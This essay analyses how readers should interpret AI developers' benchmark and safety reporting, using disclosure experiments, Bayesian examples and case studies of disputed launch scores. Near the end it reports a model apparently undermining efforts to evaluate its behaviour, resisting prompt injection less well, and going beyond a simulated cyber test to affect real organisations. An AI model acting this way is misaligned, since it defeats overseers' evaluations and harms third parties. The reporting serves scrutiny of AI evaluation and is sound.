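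The experiment had three versions. In the first, people kept the same role throughout and never learned how they had done. In the second, they also got no feedback, but the computer assigned roles again each round. In the third, the computer also assigned roles each round, and both players then saw the true number, the guess and their own earnings.

| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
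|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who disclosed a 1 | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| Senders who disclosed a 2 | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| Senders who disclosed a 3 | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| Senders who disclosed a 4 | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Senders who disclosed a 5 | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Average number behind silence | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Receivers' average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

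Most of the predicted unravelling occurred. Nearly all senders with a 4 or a 5 disclosed it, as did about 80% of those with a 3. Theory predicts that every sender with a 2 will also disclose it, but in the versions without feedback more than half did not.

Senders in the first version expected receivers to guess 2.27 on average after silence, close to the true average of 2.24. A sender with a 2 therefore had little to gain by disclosing it.

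The receivers made the mistake. They knew that silence was bad news, since they guessed below the 3 they would have guessed without any suspicion, but they underestimated how bad it was. This was partly because they underestimated how often senders disclose middling numbers. In the first version, they believed that 27% of senders with a 2 disclosed it, when 42% did, so they thought that silence hid more 2s than it did. The same people had practised hiding low numbers themselves when roles changed, but this made no difference.

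Raising the stakes didn't help either. Jin and colleagues had some people play one more round at ten times the usual rate, and the receivers still earned about 9% less than they would have with the best guess. The mistake also persisted when the secret number ran from 1 to 10.

Receivers did improve with feedback. The table shows how far their guesses after silence were above the true number, on average:

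| | Rounds 1–15 | Rounds 16–30 | Rounds 31–45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, fixed roles | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| No feedback, changing roles | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Feedback, changing roles | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.03 |

With feedback, the error had almost disappeared by the last 15 rounds. In the fairest comparison group, which also changed roles, the error was still 0.42. People who learned they had guessed too high tended to guess lower the next time nothing was reported.

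General statistics were much less useful. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues showed some people how often all the senders in their session had disclosed each number, but these people's guesses didn't improve significantly over five more rounds. The same researchers had reported that such statistics did help, in an article on the economics site VoxEU about the first version of the study, but the later result is a reason not to rely on these statistics.

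Readers of AI reports rarely get the kind of feedback that worked. If a developer leaves out a score, readers may never learn the true result, or may learn it months later from an independent tester. By then they would have to remember what they had assumed when they read the report. Jin and colleagues cite research on a similar case, which shows that film studios tend to withhold their weaker films from critics before release and that audiences don't fully allow for this.

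The experiment is only loosely comparable to AI reporting. Undergraduates guessing numbers may be more trusting than regulators or competitors, who read reports as part of their job. But silence was easy to interpret in the experiment, because every sender had a number and could disclose it for free. A developer can choose not to run a test, and Jin and colleagues note that sellers sometimes avoid collecting data so that nobody can ask for it later.

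None of these experiments tested readers of AI reports. Researchers could easily do so by showing people the same launch table with a score present, missing, or produced with an unusual setting, and asking them to estimate how the model would do in an independent test. The anecdotes don't settle how readers react. Marie noticed missing settings and grew suspicious, but TNW at first overlooked the mismatched harnesses behind Astra's lead on ARC-AGI-3.

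### How much should a departure change a reader's mind?

Unravelling is a theory about unreported results, but developers also depart from convention in other ways, such as using an unusual harness or a subset of a benchmark. Readers can treat any departure as evidence and weigh it with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after a new observation. The percentages in the following example are invented.

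Suppose that 20% of published results are overstated, meaning that a fair test would give a clearly lower score, and the rest are sound. Developers depart from the usual practice in 60% of the overstated results and 15% of the sound ones. The probability that a result with a departure is overstated is then:

(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.12 ÷ 0.24 = 50%

In an example with 1,000 results, 200 are overstated and 800 are sound. If 120 results in each group come with a departure from the shared format, a reader who picks one of these 240 at random has an even chance of picking an overstated one.

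Now suppose honest developers depart from the format much more often, in 50% of sound results, while the overstated results stay the same. Of the 520 results with a departure, 120 are then overstated, so the probability that such a result is overstated is only 23%, hardly more than the 20% the reader started with. A departure is strong evidence of overstatement only if honest developers rarely depart in the same way.

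| Departures among sound results | Probability of overstatement after a departure | Probability after a conventional report |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 50% | 11% |
| 50% | 23% | 17% |

The last column shows that a conventional report is evidence too. If honest developers rarely depart from the convention, a report that follows it roughly halves the reader's estimate of the chance that the result is overstated, though 80 of the 200 overstated results also follow it.

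For real reports, readers can often roughly estimate how common a departure is. Reuel and colleagues found no temperature setting for about 94% of the scores they examined. Even if every overstated result lacked a temperature setting, a missing setting would raise the probability of overstatement from 20% to only 21%. It is much rarer for a leading American developer to release a flagship model without a system card, so readers can reasonably infer more from that omission. But nobody has measured how often overstated results come with departures, so any precise probability for a real report would be a guess.

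The starting probability also matters. If only 5% of results are overstated, the departure that earlier raised the probability of overstatement to 50% raises it to just 17%. A reader with good reason to trust a developer can therefore still believe the score despite the departure.

Several departures in one report can quickly raise the probability that its result is overstated. If that probability starts at 20%, and two independent departures are each four times as common among overstated results as among sound ones, the first raises it to 50% and the second to 80%. But departures often have a common cause. A developer that builds a new harness may also have to change the time limit and drop the tasks that don't run on it. Readers could largely have expected those two changes from the first, so they add little evidence that the result is overstated.

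It also matters whom the departure favours. An unusual setting that lowers a developer's own score is no reason to think the score is too high. OpenAI's table for Astra includes a Humanity's Last Exam row in which a Claude model scores highest, which a developer trying to make its own model look better could have left out.

To judge a surprisingly high score, a reader likewise needs to know how often sound results are that surprising, and lately they often have been. For example, the AI Security Institute measured Astra's leap over its predecessor on the institute's hardest network, so OpenAI can't have exaggerated it. When real progress is this fast, a big jump in a developer's own table is weaker evidence of overstatement than it would be in a slow-moving field.

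### Signals that are expensive to fake

A developer with sound results can try to set itself apart by doing something that a developer with overstated results wouldn't dare to do. The economist Michael Spence made this idea famous in 1973 with a model of education, which Milgrom summarises. In the model, talented workers get more education than less talented ones because education is easier for them, so employers can treat a degree as a sign of talent. If education were equally hard for everyone, less talented workers would get just as much of it.

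Suppose a developer can invite an outside laboratory to rerun its tests on questions the developer has never seen. The developer gains 4 from readers' trust and loses 1 in staff time. If its results are overstated, it should also expect to lose 6 from the laboratory exposing them. The invitation therefore leaves a developer with sound results 3 better off and one with overstated results 3 worse off, so readers can trust a developer that issues one. But if the developer may choose a friendly laboratory or block publication, the expected loss from exposure might fall to 2. A developer with overstated results would then gain 1 by inviting the laboratory, so readers could not infer from the invitation that the results are sound.

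A long system card is weaker evidence of sound scores than the effort behind it suggests, because writing 300 pages takes about as much work whether or not the scores are sound. The length mainly shows that the developer can afford the staff. The contents can still be useful, especially if outsiders can check them.

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applies signalling theory to AI developers who want to show that their work benefits society. Rosenstock asks, among other things, how hard it is to send a signal without doing what it is supposed to indicate. A statement of ethical principles is easy to issue, so it can't show good intentions by itself. Rosenstock also warns that sending an expensive signal may keep a developer from competing successfully. A small company with sound results may be unable to pay for an outside evaluation, so readers should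 hold a missing evaluation against it less than they would against a large company.

A signal can also lose its value once developers know that readers reward it, because those with poor results then have a reason to imitate it with as little effort as possible. If readers reward error bars, for example, a developer can add error bars that cover only the randomness between runs, even when the test itself is flawed.

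### When a good developer can afford silence

Good firms sometimes have reasons to stay silent too. Jin and colleagues mention that a firm that discloses good news today will find it harder to explain its silence later, when the news is bad. A developer that expects its next model to do poorly on some test might therefore prefer not to start reporting results on that test.

Another reason is countersignalling, which the economists Nick Feltovich, Richmond Harbaugh and Ted To described in *Too Cool for School?* (2002). A middling firm has to prove that it isn't a bad one, but an excellent firm may not need to, because people already have other evidence that it isn't bad. By not offering proof, the excellent firm can even set itself apart from the middling ones.

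This example uses three kinds of developer and invented numbers. Readers don't know which kind a developer is, but they see independent reviews by the model's users. A developer can also pay for an outside audit, which costs a weak developer more because it has more to fix and more to lose.

| Developer | Value if readers knew its quality | Chance of good reviews | Cost of an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
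| Weak | 0 | 0% | 6 |
| Middling | 5 | 20% | 1 |
| Excellent | 10 | 100% | 1 |

Suppose readers assume that a developer with an audit is middling, and that one without an audit is excellent if its reviews are good and weak if they are bad. A middling developer with an audit earns 5 and pays 1 for the audit, which leaves 4. Without an audit, it earns 10 a fifth of the time and nothing otherwise, or 2 on average, so it pays for the audit. The weak developer would lose 1 by paying for an audit, and the excellent developer would get 4 instead of 10, so neither buys one. These choices match what readers expect, and the excellent and weak developers publish the same thing.

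A well-known developer could leave out a result that a newcomer has to show, and readers could be right to trust it anyway. But a missing result looks the same whether the developer is confident, careless or hiding something. Readers can tell these apart only with information from elsewhere, such as independent tests of the same model. A reputation based on earlier models is a poor substitute, because the new model may have problems that they didn't. And if nobody outside the company has used or tested the model yet, as is often true on launch day, readers have no basis for treating an omission as a sign of quality.

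## Were suspicions about unusual benchmark reporting borne out?

In four well-known disputes between 2023 and 2025, critics noticed something odd about how a developer had reported a score. Later evidence showed that the critics were usually right, at least about the narrow point they had raised. Nobody has shown that a developer invented any of the scores.

| Dispute | What critics suspected | What the evidence showed |
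|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra on MMLU, December 2023 | Google's model led only because of unequal settings | The ranking depended on the method, but Gemini also led when both models used Google's |
| Grok 3 on AIME 2025, February 2025 | xAI gave its own models an advantage over OpenAI's | With one attempt each, OpenAI's model was ahead |
| Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, April 2025 | Meta had entered a special version | The released version ranked 32nd instead of second |
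| o3 on FrontierMath, from December 2024 | OpenAI had trained on the problems or overstated the score | No sign of training on them, but the released model scored about 10% instead of 25% |

Unequal settings make a comparison unfair, though each score in it may be accurate. A score from a different version of a model may also be accurate, but customers can learn little from it about the product they can use. An undisclosed interest is a reason to check a score, but it doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong with it.

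### Gemini Ultra and the choice of method

Google announced Gemini Ultra on December 6, 2023, as the first model to beat human experts on MMLU, with 90.0% against the experts' 89.8%. It listed GPT-4 alongside at 86.4%. GPT-4's score came from five-shot prompting, the usual practice at the time. For Gemini's score, Google instead had the model reason through each question 32 times and counted the most common answer if enough of the answers agreed. Otherwise it counted a single direct answer, given without reasoning first and with random variation switched off. Google chose the required level of agreement for each model individually, using a separate set of questions.

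Google disclosed the mismatch. The launch table named the method beside each score, and the technical report, *Gemini: A Family of Highly Capable Multimodal Models* (2023), included the missing combinations:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Google's method with 32 answers | 90.04% | 87.29% |

If both models use Google's method, Gemini's lead shrinks from 3.6 points to about 2.8, so the mismatch in methods accounted for less than a point of it. The choice of method mattered far more, because GPT-4 leads by 2.7 points when both use five-shot prompting.

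Google's method also added more to Gemini's score than to GPT-4's: 6.0 points against 3.1, compared with using the single direct answer for every question. An ordinary majority vote among the 32 answers would have added only one point to Gemini's score. A company that tries several methods on its own model and advertises the best result will tend to end up with a method that suits that model, though these figures don't prove that Google designed its method to favour Gemini.

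Philipp Schmid of Hugging Face redrew Google's chart with five-shot scores for both models. Google had already argued in its report that Gemini is most accurate with a method that takes account of its uncertainty. Six days after the launch, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, responded with its own, more elaborate prompting method, which raised GPT-4's score to 90.10%. That put GPT-4 ahead of Gemini by about eight questions out of 14,000. Customers couldn't use Gemini Ultra until February 2024, so at first outsiders had little chance to check Google's scores.

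The critics were right that the ranking was fragile, since either company could take first place by changing the prompt. Any critics who thought Gemini led only because Google had used different methods for the two models were wrong. The claim about human experts was the weakest part of the announcement, because it rested on a margin of 0.2 points on a test in which an estimated 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

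### Grok 3 and the missing vote

xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported that Grok 3 had scored 93.3% on AIME 2025, that year's edition of the American mathematics competition. The text says openly that this is a cons@64 score, which comes from a vote among 64 answers. xAI's chart also showed OpenAI's o3-mini-high, but only with its score for a single attempt. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the numbers:

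| Model | One attempt | Vote among 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | Not in xAI's chart |

On AIME 2025, o3-mini-high scored 9.3 points higher than Grok 3 when each had one attempt. Grok 3 leads by 6.7 points if its majority-vote score is compared with o3-mini-high's single-attempt score. The test has 30 questions, so these gaps amount to about three questions and two questions, respectively.

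According to Kowatek (2025), OpenAI employees quickly objected on X. They had an obvious stake, but anyone could check their point against xAI's own single-attempt scores. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts.

OpenAI had used charts of this type. In its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), solid bars show the score for one attempt and shading shows the score for a vote among 64 attempts. But the chart compares only OpenAI's own models, and a table gives both scores for all three. On AIME 2024, for example, o1 scored 74.4% with one attempt and 83.3% with a vote.

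OpenAI's (2025) chart for o3-mini is closer to xAI's because it compares one model's single attempt with another's vote. Data Phoenix points out that OpenAI did this to show that o3-mini-high could beat the older o1 even when o1 had the advantage of voting. Babuschkin was right about the format but wrong about its effect on the comparison, because OpenAI handicapped the model it was promoting, while xAI handicapped its competitor.

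Even so, OpenAI's charts were hard to read. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* says readers commonly miss what the shading means, though OpenAI had explained it in a caption in its first post about o1. A company that copied the look of these charts could expect many readers to miss the difference between the two measures.

xAI couldn't have copied a voting score for o3-mini-high from OpenAI's launch post, because OpenAI released the model before the 2025 competition took place. To produce one, it would have needed 64 answers to each of the 30 questions, or 1,920 answers in all. That is not much work for a company that had just trained one of the world's largest models.

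The result might well have been close. Voting removed about 35% of o1's errors on AIME 2024, and on AIME 2025 it removed 49% of Grok 3 mini's and 70% of Grok 3's. If it had removed between 35% and 70% of o3-mini-high's errors, that model would have scored between 91% and 96%, a range that includes Grok 3's 93.3%. A pseudonymous commentator redrew the chart with voting scores for nearly every model and thought Grok looked good in it. So the evidence contradicts xAI's claim to a clear lead, but it doesn't show that Grok 3 was a poor model.

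The choice of competition probably didn't favor Grok 3. *MathArena* (2025), from the project that produced o3-mini-high's 86.6% score, compared models' rankings on AIME and two similar competitions and found correlations above 80%.

Nathan Lambert made broader complaints in *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*, published in his newsletter Interconnects. He noted that xAI showed only four language-model evaluations, when models such as DeepSeek's R1 came with 10 to 20, and that nobody outside xAI knew how much computing each score had required. A vote among 64 answers takes roughly 64 times as much computing as one answer of the same length, so a customer who paid for a single answer would not get the advertised accuracy. *Go Grok Yourself* quotes an observer who noticed that xAI had left OpenAI's o3 out of its livestream chart. That omission is easier to defend, because OpenAI had announced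 o3 but not released it.

xAI's next model did better in independent tests. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* gives Grok 4 a combined score of 88% on several mathematics competitions, compared with 85% for the previous best models. This shows that xAI could build a leading model for mathematics, but it can't justify the chart for an earlier one.

### The Llama 4 that customers didn't get

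Meta released two Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025. It advertised a rating of 1417 for the larger one, Maverick, on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site's operator, LMArena, turns the votes into ratings, and 1417 placed Maverick second.

Readers expect a rating to belong to the model the company has released. Meta had instead entered what it called an experimental chat version. It disclosed in a note under one of its charts that this version was optimised for conversation, but not how much the two versions differed. Researchers who downloaded Maverick noticed that it didn't write the long, emoji-filled answers they had seen on the Arena.

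LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model. It published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge the answers themselves, and it added the released version to the leaderboard. That version came 32nd, rated more than 100 points below the customised model. On LMArena's scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

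Meta responded that it experimented with many custom versions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained the models on test questions. Nothing LMArena published contradicts that denial. The released model's low rank shows that the advertised rating didn't apply to it, which is a different fault from training on test questions.

A later remark by Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, suggests that the problem went beyond the Arena. Branford and Kraft quote him as saying in an interview that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This is weaker evidence than the leaderboard, because LeCun had not led the Llama team and had left Meta by the time he spoke. If he was right, other scores in the launch table may also have come from versions that customers never received,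 but he didn't say which scores.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions on the Arena in the months before the Llama 4 release. LMArena allowed developers to do this and to publish only the results they liked. Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, so chance alone can separate equally good models by 17 points.

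A developer that can pick the best of many results benefits from luck. If 27 equally good versions get ratings that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. That would explain at most a fifth of Maverick's drop, so most of the drop presumably came from the tuning for conversation. The advantage from luck also disappears if LMArena rates the released model on new votes.

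LMArena disputed parts of the analysis and said that any developer could submit several versions for private testing. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, so they also had an interest in the outcome. But the number of private versions is documented, regardless of whether the policy was fair.

### o3 and the funding of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI hired mathematicians to write. Epoch keeps most of them private so that models can't learn the answers from the internet. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored 25.2%, when no other model had passed 2%. *OpenAI announces new o3 model* (2024) reported that o3 was not yet widely available, so outsiders couldn't easily repeat the test.

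On the same day, Epoch added a line acknowledging OpenAI's funding to its FrontierMath paper. Readers normally expect a benchmark's creators to name their sponsor from the start, particularly if the benchmark will be used to test the sponsor's models. Branford and Kraft report that the two organisations had agreed to keep the partnership secret until OpenAI announced o3. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions, and its promise not to train on them was only verbal.

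An Epoch contractor made the first prominent complaint in January 2025, in a post on the forum LessWrong. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, said several of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's access. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, conceded that not being more open had been a mistake and said Epoch was keeping back a separate set of problems to check results. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

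When Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, which was 15 percentage points below OpenAI's result. That gap is too large to be due to chance. OpenAI's result covered 180 problems and Epoch's covered 290, so the standard error of the difference is a little under 4 points.

Epoch offered several innocent explanations. OpenAI might have used a better scaffold or more computing power, and the two sets of problems were different. Mark Chen of OpenAI had said at the announcement that the score came from an aggressive computing setting. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 in December, said that the released o3 was a different model and that every version on sale used less computing power than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released model for speed and practical use.

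The settings can easily matter this much on FrontierMath. Six weeks after announcing o3, OpenAI reported a provisional score of over 32% for the smaller o3-mini, run at high effort and told to use a Python tool. That is higher than o3's December score, even though OpenAI presented o3-mini as a cheaper alternative.

The critics were therefore right to doubt that customers would get a model that scored 25%. The case resembles Llama 4 in this respect, but OpenAI announced o3 months before selling it, and a company can reasonably change an unfinished model. Still, when OpenAI released the model, it should have made clear that the December score no longer applied.

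There is still no good evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. A released model scoring lower than its predecessor doesn't suggest memorisation, because a reduction in computing power should harm recall less than difficult reasoning. A more direct check is to compare a model's results on problems that OpenAI has seen with its results on problems that OpenAI hasn't. In January 2026, Epoch reported such a comparison for a later model, GPT-5.2 Pro, on FrontierMath's hardest tier. The model solved 5 of the 28 problems available to OpenAI and 10 of the 20 that Epoch had held back. Training on the available problems should have produced the opposite pattern. However, the held-back problems may have been easier, and the result can't settle what happened with o3.

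Branford and Kraft discuss FrontierMath and Llama 4 together, as warning signs that powerful companies use benchmarks for their own ends. The secrecy around FrontierMath deserved criticism, because mathematicians and readers couldn't take OpenAI's role into account when they decided whether to contribute or believe the result. But OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath showed only that the company had an opportunity to cheat, whereas LMArena could put the released Llama 4 on the same leaderboard and show that the advertised rating was misleading.

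### Do reported scores run high in general?

Four famous disputes can't show how common these problems are, because people remember an unusual score that turns out to be misleading and soon forget one that holds up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) examined more systematically whether AI models look more capable on benchmarks that developers report than on those they ignore.

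To do this, they needed to compare models that had taken different tests. They assumed that each model has one overall level of capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The expected score is:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model half a unit above the difficulty should score about 62%. Ho and colleagues fitted these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On the resulting scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

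They then classed a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight large developers had ever publicly reported its performance on it, and as ignored otherwise. They kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later, because the ignored ones tend to be newer and harder. This left nine optimized-for benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, which they compared with the ten ignored ones that had results for the most models.

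Fitting the reported and ignored benchmarks separately produces two scales with different zero points. To align them, Ho and colleagues put one benchmark in both groups as an anchor, then repeated the analysis with different anchors and averaged the results. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks than on the ignored ones.

A gap of that size could arise by chance, since any two groups of benchmarks will give slightly different answers. To test this, Ho and colleagues randomly divided the other benchmarks 100 times for each anchor and measured the gap each time. The p-value is the share of random divisions that produced a gap at least as large as the real one. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so none was below the usual cutoff of 0.05. Ho and colleagues concluded that they had no statistically significant evidence that developers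 optimise for benchmarks or report scores strategically.

That is a modest finding, because the test would probably miss an effect of this size. Ho and colleagues don't give the test's statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, but we can estimate it roughly. If the random gaps follow a bell curve, an average p-value of 0.22 for a gap of 0.12 implies a standard deviation of between 0.10 and 0.16 units, depending on whether the test counts gaps in both directions. A true effect of 0.12 would then reach significance only about one time in five. For an 80% chance of detection, the effect would have to be between about 0.27 and 0.39 units, or six to eight months of progress at the average rate.

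Smaller effects could still matter to customers. Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-5's capability at 2.65, 0.14 units above o3 at 2.51, and the ten best models in their data are within about 0.2 units of one another. If one developer's scores were 0.12 units too high and its rivals' scores were accurate, its models could move up several places in the ranking.

The test also averages over all developers. If a quarter of the models gained 0.4 units from gaming and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be 0.1, and the test would very likely miss it.

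The comparison is also a poor test of the practices in the four disputes, and none of the disputed scores could have affected its result. It excludes MMLU because of its age and doesn't include Chatbot Arena or the real AIME. Its scores for FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified and a mock version of AIME come from Epoch's own runs. Such data could show the effect of a developer training its models to do well on SWE-bench Verified, but not of choosing a flattering number of attempts for a launch table, because Epoch uses the same setup for every model.

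Even a significant gap wouldn't prove that developers had gamed their benchmarks. Customers pay for coding, so developers train their models to be good at it and report many coding tests. Models might therefore do better on reported benchmarks because those benchmarks measure the skills developers are trying to improve. Several of the ignored benchmarks test very different skills, such as guessing where a photograph was taken.

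Google DeepMind funded the study, and two of the five researchers worked there. The company had an interest in a reassuring answer, but the paper discloses the funding on its first page and links to the code, so readers can see that interest and rerun the analysis. Epoch gave readers no such opportunity when it first published FrontierMath.

### A table in which the rivals win

xAI's reporting on Grok 4.6 looks very different from its Grok 3 chart. xAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), published on August 12, compares the model with its predecessor and two rivals on ten benchmarks. The table below leaves out the predecessor:

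| Benchmark | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA Intelligence Index | 61 | 61 | 62 | Claude |
| GDPVal-AA v2 | 1753 | 1728 | 1741 | Grok |
| CursorBench v3.2 | 69.9% | 67.2% | 70.5% | Claude |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 65.9% | 73% | 70% | GPT |
| FrontierCode v1.1 | 61.3% | 60.6% | 63.6% | Claude |
| APEX-Agents | 57.5% | 56.7% | 59.2% | Claude |
| Terminal-Bench v3.0 | 26% | 34.6% | 34.1% | GPT |
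| APEX-SWE | 56.4% | – | 58.8% | Claude |
| AA-Briefcase | 1577 | 1502 | 1574 | Grok |
| Harvey LAB | 15.8% | 2.5% | 11.3% | Grok |

The rivals have the best score in seven of the ten rows. xAI also put five of the benchmarks in charts near the top of the page, and Grok 4.6 leads on only one of those. For each rival, xAI used the best available score, whoever published it, which makes the rivals harder to beat.

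Onyx Digital Intelligence expected a selective marketing table, but its article *The table was honest* (2026) found this one unusually candid. It reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis also gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61 on its index. The article found more exaggeration in what people said about the results, beginning with Elon Musk's claim that the model was "objectively #1" for intelligence, speed and cost combined. Such a ranking depends on how the three are weighted, and Musk didn't say how he had weighted them.

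xAI's choice of effort settings doesn't look self-serving either. It compared Grok 4.6 at "High" effort with both rivals at "Max", although ARC Prize's *Grok 4.6* (2026) lists a further setting for Grok called "XHigh". On ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles, the higher setting raised the model's score from 65.1% to 67.1%. The comparison is still not an equal one, because companies use these labels for different amounts of computing.

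The table is less transparent about what it leaves out. It omits Claude Opus 5, which scored two points higher than Grok 4.6 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Onyx Digital Intelligence. It also omits the ARC-AGI tests, on which Grok 4.6 was much further behind than in most of the published rows. Latent Space reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, about 25 points more than Grok 4.6's best result. On ARC-AGI-3, Grok 4.6 scored 2.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. xAI had featured ARC-AGI-2 in its launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, when that model led on the test.

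A reader who suspected that xAI had left out some poor results would therefore have been right, even though the published scores were mostly unfavourable. But other developers leave out benchmarks too, and ARC Prize had published the omitted results. The omission is a reason to look beyond the table for a fuller comparison, but not to doubt the ten rows that xAI did publish.

The dispute a month later was about the mismatched harnesses behind GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score. It was more like the dispute over Grok 3, because the mismatch again favoured the model being sold. But Astra kept a large lead over GPT-5.6 Sol when both used the same harness, whereas Grok 3 had lost its lead once each model got a single attempt.

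## When does a conventional report mislead, and when is a departure justified?

The benchmark disputes of 2023 to 2025 began when critics noticed something unusual about a score. When a report follows the expected format, readers get no such warning, so weak evidence can go unnoticed for longer. Some developers have good reasons for departing from the format.

### Bad news under a reassuring headline

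Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long and has everything readers expect of such a document. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to see how openly each company reports and how much of its reporting an outsider could verify. They didn't test the models.

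Outsiders can't verify several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, some headline scores depend on Anthropic's internal test software, private methods, very large computing budgets or configurations that the public interface doesn't offer. The scores may still be right, but readers have to trust Anthropic. When Simula published its analysis, outsiders couldn't run even the public tests, because Anthropic had shut down both models worldwide to comply with a US export order.

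Simula's more serious complaint is about safety. The card includes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research by working against attempts to evaluate its behaviour. Mythos 5 also did worse at resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions slipped into a model's input) and at handling self-harm. Simula found these results under a reassuring headline, and considers this the clearest sign that the card makes the model look better than the evidence shows.

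Anthropic disclosed the regressions in the full card, but few customers read 319 pages, and a summary should tell them which findings matter. The sevenfold increase is also hard to interpret because Simula's article leaves out the underlying rates. It could mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%.

Two months later, the institute reported that Mythos 5, given a simulated network to break into, had gone beyond the test and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately left internet access on and that the usual cyber safeguards were off, so the 21% rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. The test also measured a different behaviour from the one in the card. Still, someone who had read about the regressions would have been less surprised than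 someone who had read only the headline.

OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 contained similar safety regressions. Simula also found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google about contamination and about how its models compare with competitors'. But Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data. A reader who compared only the three companies' latest cards would see that Anthropic disclosed the most about contamination but not that it used to disclose more.

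Critics can quote a regression only if a company has published it. If they criticize a flawed card more harshly than a missing one, developers have a reason to publish less. Simula partly avoids this problem by reviewing competitors' cards too.

A familiar name can also mislead readers. In its April card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used its own modified version of the ECI, a public index of models' overall capability. It changed the name a day later so that readers wouldn't confuse its version with the public leaderboard. Until then, readers could reasonably have assumed that its figures were comparable with the public ones.

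### Right conclusions with weak support

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, each covering several models, in which it argues that the danger from them is acceptable. The misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the argument into eight claims. Three of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic concludes that the risk is low.

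Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

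It matters why the risk is low, even if everyone agrees that it is. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if a model is able to cause one, tries to, and gets past the safeguards. With invented probabilities, a developer and a reviewer could reach the same verdict in opposite ways:

| | Able | Tries | Gets past safeguards | Risk now | Risk if the next model is certainly able |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
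| Developer | 40% | 1% | 25% | 0.1% | 0.25% |
| Reviewer | 1% | 40% | 25% | 0.1% | 10% |

The developer and the reviewer would both rate the current model's risk as 0.1%, but the reviewer's estimate for a more capable successor would be forty times the developer's. METR's reasoning is closer to the reviewer's, so its agreement about the models of July 2026 gives little reassurance about later ones.

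A verdict can also be right even though the tests behind it contribute almost nothing. Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous, and that a company's methods produce a reassuring report for 95% of the safe models and 90% of the dangerous ones. After a reassuring report, the probability that a model is dangerous falls only from 10% to 9.5%. Most such reports are correct, but only because most models are safe. If the methods produced reassuring reports for only 20% of the dangerous models, the probability would fall to 2.3%.

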